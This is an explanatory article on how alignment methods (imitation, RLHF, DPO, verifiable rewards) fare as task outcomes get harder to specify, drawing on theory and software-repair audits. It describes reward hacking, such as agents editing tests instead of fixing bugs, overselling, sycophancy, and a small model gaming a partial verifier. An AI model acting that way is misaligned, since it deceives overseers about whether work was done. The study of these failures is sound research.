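# How alignment techniques degrade as task outcomes become harder to specify

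## What makes the outcome of a task easy or hard to specify?

Alignment in artificial intelligence is the work of getting a trained system to do what the people who build and use it intend. To train such a system, developers need a specification, which defines success for the system or its grader. It may be a rule, a reward function, a suite of tests, some examples or only an instruction. Specifiability is how fully a developer can write down a task's intended outcome and how easily results can be checked against that description. It varies widely between tasks.

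The outcome of a chess game is easy to specify because the rules settle who won, and a short program can apply them. A program can also check parts of driving, such as whether the car collided with something or rolled through a stop sign. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, concede that they do not know how to express the whole of "drive safely and comfortably" as a quantity to minimize. Good advice on a moral dilemma, such as whether to report a brother who drives drunk, is hard to specify because informed people disagree about which advice is good, and a longer list of criteria would not make them agree.

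"Hard to specify" can refer to at least five properties, and a task can have some without the others, so a single scale is not enough to compare tasks. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, described a continuum from well structured to ill structured problems, with no real boundary along it. Recent work on language models often uses two categories instead. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for instance, calls a task verifiable when a definitive ground truth exists to measure the answer against, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective. Driving fits neither category well, because collisions are not subjective, yet no ground truth covers the whole job.

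### Five properties behind one phrase

The most obvious factor is whether a formal criterion exists, meaning one that a program can apply. Simon's first requirement for a well structured problem was a definite test and a mechanizable way to apply it. House design has no such test at the start, and chess has one only for the game as a whole. Simon pointed out that the "best move" in a given position exists in principle, but no machine can compute it in practice, so a chess program maximizes an approximate evaluation of the position instead. That evaluation is a proxy, the measurable quantity a system optimizes in place of the intended outcome. Chess programmers can tolerate an approximate proxy because they can always check it against who wins.

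A task may also have a criterion that covers only part of the intention. The best measurements of this come from software repair. Usually, an AI agent receives a bug report from a real project and writes a patch, which counts as a fix if it passes hidden tests. The tests are the verifier, meaning any program, model or person that decides whether an output is a success. A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

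Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 such tasks, and re-graded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. One original test tried only text strings as passwords, and 25 patches passed it without handling any other kind of input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection that developers use for training. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and running a script then exposed something the patch had broken. Even by that strict rule, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. They also found that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, in about half of those cases because it checked for behaviour that the bug report didn't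 request.

Some test suites let fewer wrong programs through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found only 4 wrong patches among the 216 that passed (1.85%), and cites 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. It attributes its low rate to the fact that a debugging patch starts from a nearly correct program, so a weak suite has fewer errors to catch.

These numbers are shares of passing patches, so they depend on the agent as well as on the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 20% of wrong patches. If half of an agent's patches are correct, 17% of those that pass are wrong. If only a tenth are correct, 64% of those that pass are wrong. Comparing verifiers across two domains this way therefore requires agents of similar strength in both.

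Checking an output also takes effort, which is naturally measured as time per verdict. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples across the whole range. A solved sudoku takes moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The generation-verification gap is how much easier it is to check a good output than to produce one, and it can be negative, as the fact-checking example shows.

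Judge agreement is how often independent competent judges give the same verdict on the same output. Raw percentages flatter it, because two judges who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues' two AI judges reached 0.80 on the question of which tasks had suspect tests, which is high. A good summary is a harder case. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, a proposal to set AI agents Minecraft tasks with written goals, observe that its quality depends on which details of the article matter, and that this depends on context and resists formalization. They also accept that different people will not give exactly the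 same judgments of the same performance.

High agreement does not guarantee a correct verdict, though. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes tasks where the reference solution and the verifier made the same mistake because they derived the answer in the same way. The two agreed perfectly, and the verifier rejected every correct answer.

Low agreement has two quite different causes. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates them with information theory. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the right output. The ceiling on reliability is

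$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad 1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u .$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The gap between them has two parts. The first, $\delta_r$, comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as further tests for a medical diagnosis. The second, $\delta_u$, comes from questions whose answer varies with the reader or the culture, so added context can't close it. Formal proofs and fully specified code have neither. When many outputs are right, as with code, $Y$ has to stand for a class of equivalent outputs rather than an exact string.

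SWE-Gym contains an example of $\delta_r$. When Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to a task's description, their base model went from zero successes in eight attempts to seven. Majumdar classifies open-ended advice as having a permanent gap. That is debatable for moral advice that takes a side in an old dispute, since someone who thinks moral questions have right answers would call part of the gap missing information. This disagreement probably matters little for training, because neither side can give a verifier that information.

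The last property is delay, the time between an act and the outcome that shows whether the act was good. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but would take years to test. Simon mentions Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked. Delay differs from the effort of checking, since a leak is easy to notice but appears only when it rains.

The table places eight tasks on these axes. Only the proof and software rows contain measured numbers, and the other entries are rough estimates.

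| Task | Formal criterion | What it leaves out | Time per check | Judge agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a chess game | Yes | Nothing | Under a second | Near total | End of the game |
| Prove a stated theorem, with a proof checker | Yes | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant | Seconds; about 28 minutes for a huge proof | Near total | None |
| Fix a bug, with tests | Yes | 20% to 26% of passing patches were wrong in two audits | Seconds to minutes | High (kappa of 0.80 between two AI judges on flawed tests) | Minutes; months for a hidden bug |
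| Robot puts a cup on a shelf | Partly: the cup's position | Spills, force, people nearby | Seconds | High | Seconds |
| Drive safely and comfortably | Partly: collisions, traffic law | Comfort, courtesy, trade-offs | Minutes of footage | Moderate | Long, because crashes are rare |
| Summarize an article | No | | Minutes of reading | Moderate | Little |
| Answer a medical question | Partly: a known diagnosis | Urgency, tone, the patient's circumstances | Minutes of a doctor's time | Moderate, lower for advice than for diagnosis | Days to years |
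| Advise on a moral dilemma | No | | Minutes, and never final | Low | Years, or never |

A task can be easy to specify by one column and hard by another. A summary has no formal criterion, but a reader who knows the article can judge it in minutes. The diet has a fairly clear criterion, the health of the people who eat it, but the effects take a very long time to appear. Wei argues that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checks are fast, many checks can run at once, verdicts track quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. These conditions overlap heavily with the columns above, but they describe what makes training convenient, and a task could meet most of them with a verifier that measures the wrong thing.

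### Specified is not the same as easy

Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was an extremely hard task with an almost perfectly specified outcome. The statement is relatively compact, but mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who worked with its model Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. One independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

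Checking a formal proof still requires some human judgment. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within about a day, against four criteria. Two of these concern the specification rather than the proof: that the formal statement in Lean's mathematical library correctly expresses the hypothesis, and that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement. Programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement, but experts in number theory had to confirm that the statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's core and in other checkers. This is why the community runs several independent checkers on the same proof, including some that it has proved correct.

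A polite refusal is easy to produce but hard to specify. Any current chatbot can turn down a request to forge a prescription in two courteous sentences. But nobody has a formal test for courtesy, and judges may disagree about whether the reply is kind or preachy.

People mistake poorly specified tasks for hard ones when no agent ever solves them. Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the never-solved tasks in a sample from SWE-Gym had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that their base model sometimes solved. When they added the missing requirement to flawed task descriptions, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. *K2-Horizon*, by contrast, describes a real failure, in which all four attempts at a materials-science problem divided by 1,000 instead of multiplying. Its developers trust a score of zero only after an independent check substitutes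 the expected answer into the original problem.

Yu and colleagues conclude that task difficulty and test quality are independent. They could strengthen the tests for a similar share of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, where the best agent scored 78.80%, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the best scored 45.89%. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for independence in general. Their result is still compatible with evidence that test errors are more common on hard tasks, because their comparison mostly concerns tests that accept wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues also found such errors at every level of difficulty, in 19% to 36% of passing patches. The errors concentrated in "hard" tasks are false negatives, because a test that rejects correct fixes makes any task look hard.

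How well a task is specified does not determine whether people will notice a failure. Driving is only partly specified, but everyone notices a crash. The 25 faulty password patches passed a formal test, and their scores did not reveal the faults, which appeared only when Yu and colleagues tried other inputs.

The word "specifiable" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy calls a task specifiable when a programmer can write down the procedure for doing it, and verifiable when an automated process can reward the result. In alignment, specifiability is about the outcome. The goal of chess, for example, can be stated in one line, though nobody can write down how to play as well as the best programs. Karpathy adds that where no automatic reward exists, developers have to hope that skills generalize from other tasks, or fall back on weaker means such as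 imitation.

### What each training method needs to know

If a program can score the result, developers can train on that score, which is called a verifiable reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form, $R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$, where the reward is 1 if the answer $y$ matches the reference answer $y^*$, ignoring differences in formatting, and 0 otherwise. A proof checker or a test suite can replace the reference answer. An all-or-nothing score is too coarse for open-ended answers, which may meet some requirements and miss others. For these, developers often use a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a human or AI judge applies. Imitation, reward learning and preference optimization can all work without a formal criterion, but they differ in what they require instead.

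Imitation starts with a record of people doing the task. The developer splits the record into pairs, each with a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the person took, and trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ (the rule by which the system picks its actions) to give those actions high probability. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

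For a language model, $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next word or word fragment, and developers call the procedure supervised fine-tuning. It requires demonstrators who do the task acceptably, but nobody has to judge outcomes. The drawback is that the loss weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data, regardless of how much is at stake.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a driving example in which a more dangerous model has a lower average loss. On a wide road, a human might drift slightly left or right, and a model that predicts this drift better has a slightly lower loss on nearly every frame. Suppose the reduction is 0.001 per frame and a rare hazard appears once in 100,000 frames. If the same model gives only 50% probability to avoiding the hazard, its loss on that one frame rises by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, or 0.0000069 per frame on average. The reduction from better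 drift prediction is more than a hundred times larger than this increase.

Reward learning fits a model of what people want and then trains a policy to score well on it. In the common version the system writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to many such choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

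$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 1, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard safeguard at this stage, a penalty with weight $\beta$ on drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In what follows, "reward learning" includes RLHF and methods that infer a reward from people's behaviour instead of their comparisons.

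Comparisons are easier to collect than demonstrations when judging a task is easier than doing it, and judges don't have to say what makes an answer good. But the formula for fitting a reward model to comparisons uses only differences in reward. A judge who sees two bad pieces of advice still has to pick one, and the label doesn't record that both were bad. If half the judges firmly prefer one answer to a moral question and half firmly prefer the other, the fitted difference is zero, the same as if every judge were indifferent. And when the results of advice take time to appear, a judge who must choose today can go only by how the advice looks.

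Preference optimization uses the same kind of comparisons and leaves out the separate reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximizes reward minus the drift penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Read backwards, this means that any policy implies a reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one subtracts two rewards. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on the policy itself, where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the other:

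$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In its basic form, DPO needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, which makes it simpler to run than RLHF. It also means that nothing scores the new answers the policy begins to favour during training. In RLHF, a reward model scores them, though not always correctly.

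### Names for what goes wrong

Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the difference between what developers actually want, $r^*$, and the proxy reward, $\tilde r$. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the intended outcome, as when an agent edits the tests instead of fixing the bug. Overselling is presenting incomplete or flawed work as more successful than it is. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

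Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. For example, suppose a game always places a coin at the right-hand end of the level and rewards the agent for reaching it. An agent that has learned only to run right will collect every coin in training but run past a coin placed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the terms closely related to reward hacking. A developer can fight reward hacking by improving the reward, but this does not help with goal misgeneralization because the reward was already correct.

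## What does theory predict when the specification is incomplete?

Most specifications leave something out, often harmlessly. Several groups of theorists have worked out conditions under which an omission causes harm. Their results cover training on a reward in some detail, imitation less well, and preference optimization hardly at all. Most of these results describe what can happen in the worst case, not how often it happens.

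### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

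If $J_1$ is the proxy reward and $J_2$ is the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. Roughly, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here when their combined value is no greater than the value of any single room that remains.

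The proxy is no longer safe once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing the other half, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the attic robot 0.5 and the kitchen robot 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Over all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable if and only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy identically. Neither case helps when the specification is incomplete, because a constant reward provides no training signal and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly already captures everything needed to choose between policies.

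The reason is easiest to see for policies that can flip a weighted coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and each scores the worst at 0% and the best at 100%. Suppose also that some other policy scores 70% on the true reward but only 40% on the proxy. A policy that plays the best policy with probability 55% and the worst otherwise scores 55% on both. Switching to it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a switch is ruled out only if the two scores agree for every policy.

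Considering only a finite list of policies guarantees that an informative unhackable proxy exists, though the developer may have written a different proxy. Considering only policies that score near the top, or only those that act almost deterministically, doesn't help.

However, a proxy can be hackable even if training never exploits it, because the definition includes reversals that are harmless or that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes, yet the existence of a policy with a low proxy score and a huge true value is enough to make the pair hackable. The theorem also doesn't measure how incomplete a proxy is. It classifies both a driving reward that omits only courtesy and one that omits collisions as hackable. The theorem therefore shows that failures become possible as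 soon as the proxy misranks any two policies, but not whether they become more frequent as tasks become harder to specify.

### When omitted attributes compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent keeps increasing the proxy's value as far as those limits allow.

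They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Only revenue and engagement go into the proxy. The numbers below are one possible path through this model, for a site that starts with high diversity and well-being:

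| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls below where it started.

The damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero in this example. The main theorem covers cases where at least one omitted attribute can fall much further. It also assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which is plausible when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or is harder to achieve. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, regardless of the algorithm the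 agent uses.

Unlike the definition of hackability, this model predicts when harm occurs. A little optimization of an incomplete proxy can help, but further optimization eventually does harm. Researchers have since measured this pattern in learned reward models. The model also implies that the omissions to worry about are those that compete with the proxy for something scarce.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to leave a large and unknown set of attributes untouched. The second is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent might waste resources, the best worst-case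 strategy is to switch it off at once. Revising the proxy also requires people to see the state of the world as it changes. A recommendation team might manage that for diversity, but people can't do it for advice whose effects appear years later.

A proxy can also do harm by rewarding something the true objective doesn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an instrumental goal, useful only as a step, to reach a terminal goal with reward $M$. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of $M/20$ for each step spent at the instrumental goal. With $M = 100$ and a cycle of 200 steps, pursuing the terminal goal yields about 0.5 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5, so an agent that maximizes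 the proxy never reaches the terminal goal. Human judges who can't yet see an outcome may well introduce this kind of error by rewarding whatever looks like progress towards it.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists studied a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and focus on the basic skills on the test.

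Suppose nobody can measure creative thinking. Let $B_1$ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and $B_2$ the value of a little more on creative thinking. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for test scores is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$C_{12}$ measures how much effort on basic skills raises the cost of further effort on creative thinking, and $C_{22}$ measures how much effort on creative thinking raises that same cost. Suppose $B_1 = 10$ and $C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.5$. If $B_2 = 10$, the best rate of pay for test scores is 5, half of what they are worth. If $B_2 = 20$, the best rate is zero. If the two kinds of teaching instead support each other, with a ratio of −0.5, and $B_2 = 10$, the best rate is 15, so the school should pay more for test scores than they are worth on their own.

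They also show that if a home renovation is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, and the contractor's effort on that quality makes it harder to finish on time, the best contract includes no bonus for punctuality.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, regard misspecified rewards in AI as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", much as economists regard incomplete contracts. In their driving example, developers can reward a car fairly well for reaching its destination quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. They suggest that developers may need to make the reward for arriving quickly weaker than it could be, so that the much less reliable reward for cooperation can have its full effect. Sometimes developers should leave an easily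 measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

This carries over to an AI system only if the system has something like a teacher's limited attention. A model doesn't get tired, but an answer has limited length, a car can't both take a gap in traffic and leave it open, and a penalty on drift from the reference model limits how far training can move the policy. When measured and unmeasured qualities compete for these limited resources, the theory predicts that strong rewards will do harm. When the qualities support each other, it predicts that strong rewards will help, so training on checkable problems could improve performance on uncheckable ones. We can't determine from the theory which case applies to a given task.

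Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that teachers on a fixed wage do some creative teaching, because they like their work up to a point. The nearest equivalent in a language model is probably whatever it has learned from human writing before any reward training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come close to this idea with the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the path, the worker walks around it. The contract never mentions vases, but law and custom fill the gap. A robot with the same contract as its reward function knocks the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on such outside norms, and they doubt that anyone could write the norms into the reward.

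### Imitation errors grow with the length of the task

An imitator has no outcome score to exploit, so its characteristic problem is different. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the learner's action differs from the expert's in the situations that the expert visits. If $J$ now stands for total cost, $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi^*$ for the expert, behavioural cloning guarantees

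$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. The other arises because one mistake can lead the learner into situations that no demonstration covers, where it may go wrong at every remaining step.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1000$, the extra cost could be as high as 1000. But a task of 1000 steps can't cost more than 1000 in total, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound is large partly because errors really can compound. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each output depends on the one before, so an error persists until another error cancels it. With the same error rate of 0.001 and 1000 steps, their formula gives an average of about 284 wrong outputs.

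In their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the developer retrains with those labels added to the data. The extra cost is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, $u$ is about 1 and so is the extra cost, instead of 1000. If a single mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which removes the advantage.

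*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) narrows the gap between the two approaches. It analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard choice for language models, and assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. For a deterministic expert who follows the same rule at every step, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert, for a given number of demonstrations, then grows only in proportion to $T$, and interaction can't improve on that without further assumptions. This is consistent with the older result, which holds the error rate per step fixed, because longer demonstrations contain more examples of the expert's rule and so lower that rate.

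Both of Ross and colleagues' bounds hold for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, including one that the learner never observes. The bounds therefore don't depend on whether anyone can write the outcome down, and a more precise goal would not by itself tighten them.

How hard a task is to specify can still matter indirectly, through the demonstrations. The bounds compare the learner with the expert, so a perfect copy of a driver who rolls through stop signs will roll through them too. And if demonstrators disagree, as they would about whether to report a brother who drives drunk, no single action matches them all, so $\varepsilon$ can't be small however much data the developer collects.

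### Replacing one proxy with many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that developers stop looking for one adequate proxy. They represent the intention as a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ over requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution of situations $\mathcal{D}$ in which it applies and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. The goal is a model $h$ that minimizes

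$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big],$$

the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement. Training uses only some of the requirements, so alignment becomes a question of generalization, namely whether success extends to the others. They call the framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of when success on examples carries over to new examples.

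In driving, a single imitation loss can favour the more dangerous of two models. Imitating human drivers in ordinary traffic and avoiding collisions in hazardous scenes can instead be separate requirements. Once the imitation loss is below its threshold, predicting a driver's harmless drift more accurately gives no further credit, so it can't compensate for collisions. The collision requirement can also have a large weight, no matter how rare hazards are on real roads.

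The framework gives concrete guarantees for testing. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and a developer wants to catch any model that violates more than 5% of requirements by a margin of more than 0.1. By the framework's theorem, 120 freshly drawn requirements with 35 examples each are enough. A model that bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 120. The developer has to finalize the model before drawing the test, because tuning it on the results voids the guarantee.

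Learning is much less settled than testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a procedure that, under strong assumptions, satisfies all the training requirements at once by repeatedly giving more weight to those the model still fails. They leave open how many training requirements a learner must see before success extends to unseen ones, and where the distribution of requirements should come from. A thousand near-duplicates may miss an important aspect of the task, and an AI system that writes requirements may miss the same problems as the model it tests. When moral advice is disputed, people would also disagree about which requirements to include and how much each should count.

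Reward learning is another way to fill in what developers can't write, but it also has a limit. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a system that writes several answers and learns from labelled examples which one to select. They assume that each answer is either good or bad, and that the true reward belongs to a known class of candidates. No fixed amount of labelled data is enough in every case unless this class has a finite "alignment dimension". This is the largest number of answer pairs for which, whichever answer we pick from each pair, some reward in the class labels all the picked answers good and the others bad. Feedback can therefore complete a partial specification only if something already limits what the missing part could be. The theorem doesn't cover questions on which informed people disagree, because it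 assumes that each answer has one correct label.

### A hard task can look like a badly specified one

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training on verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verifier sometimes accepts wrong outputs. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model produces a correct output and $p_H$ the probability that it produces a wrong one that passes. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the hacked share of accepted outputs is

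$$q = \frac{p_H}{p_G + p_H}.$$

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are wrong but pass the checker. On a task where 10% of outputs are correct, the hacked share of passing outputs is 0.01/0.11, or 9%. On a harder task where only 0.1% are correct, it is 0.01/0.011, or 91%. The hacked share is ten times higher only because the task is harder, since the checker and the frequency of wrong outputs that pass it are the same. An experimenter who compares an easy, clear task with a hard, vague one could mistake this for an effect of vagueness.

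The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also affects later training, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues show that wrong outputs pull the policy towards themselves in proportion to this share. In a small simulation, correctness improved throughout when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. They set these starting shares directly and did not vary difficulty, but the arithmetic suggests that hard tasks will often start with a high hacked share.

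They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the shortcut was unusually easy to find. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record couldn't have exposed the problem, because its prompts, outputs and verdicts would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. Independent information is necessary, but it needn't be complete. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers against the full rules and used the results to correct training, 95.2% of answers were correct. However, the theory assumes that verifiers never reject correct work, which limits where it applies because many SWE-Gym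 tasks have tests that reject it.

### What the theories predict for each method

In reward learning, theory predicts that optimizing an incomplete reward can help at first and then do harm. The losses should appear in the qualities the reward omits, mainly those that compete with the rewarded ones. Judges can overlook more when a task is vaguer, so failures should become more common as tasks become harder to specify, but only with enough optimization. Verifiable rewards have the same problem if they check only part of the task, and the share of solutions that exploit the check should also rise with task difficulty.

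How well imitation works should depend on the length of the task, whether mistakes are reversible, and how good and consistent the demonstrators are. A vague task and a precise one of equal length should produce similar shortfalls relative to the demonstrators, as long as the demonstrators agree and the learner matches them equally well on both. The learner should also rarely do much better than the demonstrators. If imitators fell further behind on vaguer tasks with all these factors held equal, the theory would be incomplete.

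None of these results covers preference optimization separately, so predictions about it are less certain. DPO fits an implicit reward to the same comparisons that RLHF uses, so both miss anything the judges overlook. But basic DPO doesn't generate new outputs and push towards those that score best, so we would expect it to find fewer exploits than RLHF on the same flawed comparisons, and to make more of its errors on answers unlike any in its fixed data.

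## How do the three methods do in games with a clear win condition?

Board games and video games show how well each training method works when a program can check the whole outcome, and which failures remain.

### What a correct reward buys

AlphaGo, a program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, allows a direct comparison between imitation and training on wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network first trained to predict experts' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions, the network chose the expert's move 57.0% of the time. The researchers then copied it and trained the copy further by playing it against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without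 looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best previous network that had learned only from human moves won 11% of its games against Pachi.

An automatic win condition also lets developers generate as much labelled data as their resources allow. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games to predict the winner from a position, it memorized the results of particular games. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained instead on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

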